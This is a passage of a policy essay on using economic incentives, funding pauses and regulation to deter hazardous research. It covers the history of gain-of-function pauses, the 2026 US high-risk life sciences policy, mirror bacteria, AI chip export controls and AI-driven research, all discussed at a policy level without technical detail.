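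People had more warning of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, almost 12 years before the first bomb exploded. That would have been long enough for an incentive to work at the speed Popp measured, if people had taken the danger seriously. But Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had just dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". When Szilard and Einstein later persuaded the American government to take the danger seriously, it paid to develop the bomb.

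Szilard also had trouble keeping the idea quiet, because he could hardly persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spread it. Any deterrent to hazardous research has this problem. Governments can't tax a hazardous technique without naming it, whereas expensive petrol discourages driving without any explanation. Nielsen suspects that early warnings about AI inspired some of the founders of the leading AI companies.

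The danger may not come from any single technology that incentives could steer research away from. Manheim (2018), in *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, argues that useful technologies can become dangerous simply by accumulating. Modern farms, for example, depend on satellites, chip factories and remote computers, and a failure in one of these systems could spread to the others. Manheim describes differential technological development as fencing off the parts of a landscape most likely to contain fatal traps, which doesn't help if the danger grows with the total area explored. Subsidizing sturdier systems might help, because companies have too little reason to pay for stability that mostly benefits others.

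### Substitutes, funders and borders

A weapon may have no safe substitute, but civilian scientists who work with a dangerous pathogen usually have another goal, such as a better vaccine, and may be able to reach it more safely. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) explains how the US government applied this idea in its 2013 rules for research on H5N1 bird flu. The government would fund experiments that made the virus more transmissible only if no safer method could answer the same question and nature could plausibly produce the same virus. If nature could not, the research would protect people mainly against a disease that only the research itself was likely to cause. The version of the rules published in 2024 left out this second condition, which Epstein considers an important loss.

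Most of the estimates for energy and drugs describe profit-seeking companies, whereas hazardous research often depends on public funds. If one health agency pays for nearly all of a field's research, it can withdraw the money at once, a far larger change than the price changes used to estimate most of the elasticities. But a defence ministry that wants a weapon has no reason to deter its own laboratories, and a tax on civilian profits doesn't affect them.

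A government can cut only the rewards it controls. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified publications from 2000 to mid-2022 on gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger properties, and loss-of-function research, which weakens or removes them. Researchers with American affiliations contributed to about half of these publications. An American deterrent would not affect most of the other half, and the experience with stem cells suggests that some of the American work would move to foreign partners. The publications include much harmless research, so the American share of the dangerous research could be higher or lower.

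A deterrent also works poorly when the danger is a by-product of useful research. CSET found that scientists use the same procedures for gain- and loss-of-function experiments and often do both in one study, so a rule against one would affect the other. Scientists may not know in advance which result they will get. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) describes how the virologist Troy Sutton studied H7N9, a bird flu virus that was expected to have trouble spreading between ferrets, but it sometimes infected animals in neighbouring cages and picked up new mutations in the process. A subsidy for electric cars is easier to target because officials can easily tell them from petrol cars.

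### Pauses in dangerous pathogen research

Scientists themselves organised the first pause. Two teams had altered the H5N1 flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't pass from person to person. In January 2012 the teams' leaders and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year and then ended it. Bostrom adds that the public argument over whether to publish the results may have drawn more attention to them than ordinary publication would have.

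The US government began its own pause in October 2014, after federal laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these accidents involved engineered viruses. The government stopped funding research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. The pause covered every federal agency, so scientists couldn't apply to a different one instead. Agency heads could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security, and the pause didn't restrict private money. HHS, the US health department, said the pause was meant to give it time to assess the risks and benefits and develop a new policy. The department adopted new review rules in December 2017, and the government lifted the pause.

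No study seems to have measured how much of this research stopped for good. Sutton's career suggests the pause only postponed some of it. When the pause began, he told his wife it might be time to leave academic research, according to the NZ Herald. In 2018 he proposed a new study, adding the mutations he had found to H7N9 and testing how well the virus infected ferrets. One scientist's choices are weak evidence about a field, but implant research also recovered after the government removed the deterrent.

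An interruption can also drive people out of research. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, used tax and earnings records to follow people in laboratories that depended on a single large NIH grant. When the funding lapsed for more than 30 days, the chance that they were no longer working in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, or 40 per cent. These were delays in ordinary grants, unrelated to safety. A pause on only one kind of experiment should have less effect on scientists who can continue their other work.

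Public fear may have deterred research more than the official pause did. *Lab Leak Fight Casts Chill Over Virology Research*, a *New York Times* story on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's website, describes how suspicion that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory made funding scarce for scientists who collect or alter dangerous pathogens.

In May 2025 the White House ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and promised detailed restrictions within months. By September the deadlines had passed without a new policy, and the NIH appeared to still be funding risky work on viruses, according to the magazine Reason (2025). The government published the policy in July 2026.

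The new policy defines dangerous research by its results, whereas earlier rules relied on lists of regulated pathogens (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). It bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and that either aims at any of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one. These outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. If a project has only the potential to lead to such an outcome, an independent board must review it first. Agencies had until late November 2026 to publish detailed guidance. Projects that officials had already flagged stay on hold until NIH's own requirements are ready (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

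A definition based on results can cover pathogens that nobody thought to list, but it also affects useful research. About half of the 40 projects on hold since 2025 concern tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Other projects on hold concern antibodies.

The penalties make overreaction more likely. Those who break the rules can lose their federal funding and face a five-year ban on new federal grants for life science research. Like the suppliers of implant materials, a laboratory that could gain one modest grant but lose nearly all its income has good reason to avoid even doubtful cases. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls on risky pathogen research, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according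 to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious diseases.

Scientists may respond by changing their language. In early 2025 the US government released a list of undesirable words. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) found in *Science under Threat?* that economists at universities that rely heavily on the National Science Foundation soon used those words much less in sensitive contexts. Such a drop can mean that researchers have changed their subject or only their vocabulary. An official who screens grant applications for dangerous experiments has the same difficulty telling which has happened.

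There are also ways around the ban. ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) prohibits federal support for life science research in "countries of concern", but foreign governments can still pay for the same experiments. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a working group will explore controls on privately funded research. Epstein had concluded that extending the previous policy to private research would require new regulations or a new law. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor research that combines biology with AI, including computer simulations, but that the policy does not ban AI from hazardous projects.

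People also disagree about which research is protective, and offering an incentive doesn't resolve that disagreement. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (October 2026) reported that the NIH had revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers objected that the ban conflicts with the network's purpose. Finding a virus early may help doctors prepare for it, but collecting unknown viruses risks infection or escape.

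### Mirror-image bacteria

The 2026 policy counts the creation of "mirror organisms" as dangerous research (Clemson University, 2026). Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, and all known life builds its proteins and DNA from the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. Immune systems might not recognise it and predators might not be able to digest it, so in theory it could threaten every kind of life. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024), 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build mirror cells, argued that nobody should create such bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe.

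Mirror bacteria look like a much better case for deterrence than flu research. Scientists recognised the hazard before anyone could build them, and the goal is easy to define. The most obvious commercial use is making mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as long-lasting drugs, but chemists can make many of these without a living mirror cell. Few careers depend on the bacteria. If research in a field leads to more of it, as it seems to among carmakers, a field is easiest to discourage before it has built up much knowledge.

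Still, Bostrom's elastic bands apply here too, because better methods for making large mirror-image molecules would help drug developers and also bring a mirror cell closer. Scientists disagree about whether a ban makes sense at this stage, and 虎嗅网 says that no government has yet passed a law against the research. The American rule removes only federal money. It will also be hard to tell whether the rule has worked, because nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium when it took effect, and a decade might have passed without one anyway.

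### Who pays for AI, and what do they want?

AI meets fewer of these conditions. Companies expect enormous profits from it, governments want it for their armies and police, and many of the dangerous abilities come from the same progress as the useful ones. For example, a model that is better at finding security holes can help attackers as well as the people who repair them.

Government purchases can influence AI research. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied Chinese facial recognition companies that won police contracts. Companies developed more commercial software after winning a contract from a police agency that could collect a lot of surveillance video than after winning one from an agency that could collect little. This is plausibly because they could reuse the data, or the algorithms they had trained on it, in products for private customers.

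This is discouraging for anyone who regards mass surveillance as the hazard. The government was the customer, so it had no wish to deter the research, and its contracts also strengthened the companies' civilian business. A democratic government could use the same method to buy safer systems. But the comparison is between two kinds of police contract, so it doesn't measure how much AI research the contracts added in total or what other work the companies gave up.

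Export controls on computer chips are closer to a deterrent. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The theory of induced innovation predicts that Chinese companies will respond by trying to do more with fewer or weaker chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to do this when it reported in December 2024 that it had trained a leading model cheaply, on chips that Nvidia had adapted to comply with the first version of the rules. But every AI company wants to spend less on computing, so DeepSeek might have developed the same methods without the controls. Isolating their effect would require showing that Chinese research shifted towards efficiency more than similar research elsewhere did. If so, the controls would have delayed Chinese companies while encouraging methods that make dangerous models cheaper for everyone.

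Nielsen raises the possibility of an "AI danger tax", which would charge companies for the harm their products do to others, including harm from models they release for anyone to download. He compares it to a carbon tax but notes that harm that has already happened is easier to tax than a future catastrophe, and that the same models may also benefit outsiders. He adds that some projects run by anonymous volunteers may have no revenue to tax.

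Fast revenue growth could also quickly offset the effect of a tax on AI. Suppose the tax takes 20 per cent of revenue and the elasticity of research with respect to revenue is 0.5, a figure borrowed from medicine. Research would then be about 11 per cent lower than without the tax. But if revenue doubles every year, the tax would set companies' revenue back by only four months, and a tax that took half would set it back by a year. Energy and drug markets grow far more slowly, so the same tax would set companies in those industries back by much longer.

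Drago is more hopeful, partly because so few people can do the most advanced AI research. He reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and reportedly had to add another half a billion. If so few people matter that much, persuading some of them to work on safer systems could change the field more than a tax would. He also expects a large market for products that protect people from AI's effects, such as tools that help workers compete with automation. This market is strongest while ordinary people still have wages to spend, so he wants developers to build such tools soon.

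Drago is answering Barnett and colleagues, who argue that systems that replace workers completely will eventually outcompete tools that assist them. They also say that other technologies were easy to restrain because they had good substitutes, which AI lacks. Neither side has the kind of evidence that economists collected on drugs and energy. The billion-dollar offer supports the sceptics as much as Drago, because a funder may have to match it to hire such people for safety research.

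The effect also depends on how much money is already in the field, and companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. There is no agreed figure for spending on safety research in 2026, partly because companies do much of it themselves and the same work can make a model both safer and more useful. Suppose, for illustration, that safety research receives $1 for every $100 spent on making AI more capable. Doubling the safety budget could add a lot of protective research, especially if talented people are willing to move into it. But even if every extra dollar came out of capabilities research, that research would shrink by only 1 per cent. Money for safety could therefore bring protection forward without noticeably delaying the hazard.

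### When AI systems do the research

AI systems can already do some research tasks without help, which may change how easily research responds to incentives. Myers found that scientists need a lot of money to change topic, partly because the new topic requires knowledge that takes years to acquire. An AI system that already knows the new field's literature could reduce the amount needed. It also has no career to protect, so the pivot penalty should matter less. And a company can move its computing budget to another project much faster than it can retrain its staff. AI will therefore probably make research easier to redirect, but no study has measured this. In biology, changing fields may still require expensive equipment and months of experiments.

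If the inference is right, it helps those who want to fund protective research. Goolsbee found that some public money goes to higher pay because trained scientists are scarce. A funder who can buy computing time doesn't have to wait for universities to train more scientists, so more funding could produce research much sooner.

The same change would make deterrence harder. If AI made a line of research ten times cheaper, a field that had lost nine-tenths of its funding could do as much as before. Outsiders could also enter a hazardous field more easily. The 2012 pause in bird flu research needed the agreement of only 39 scientists. A similar pause would be much harder to arrange if AI systems gave thousands of other people the skills to do the same experiments.
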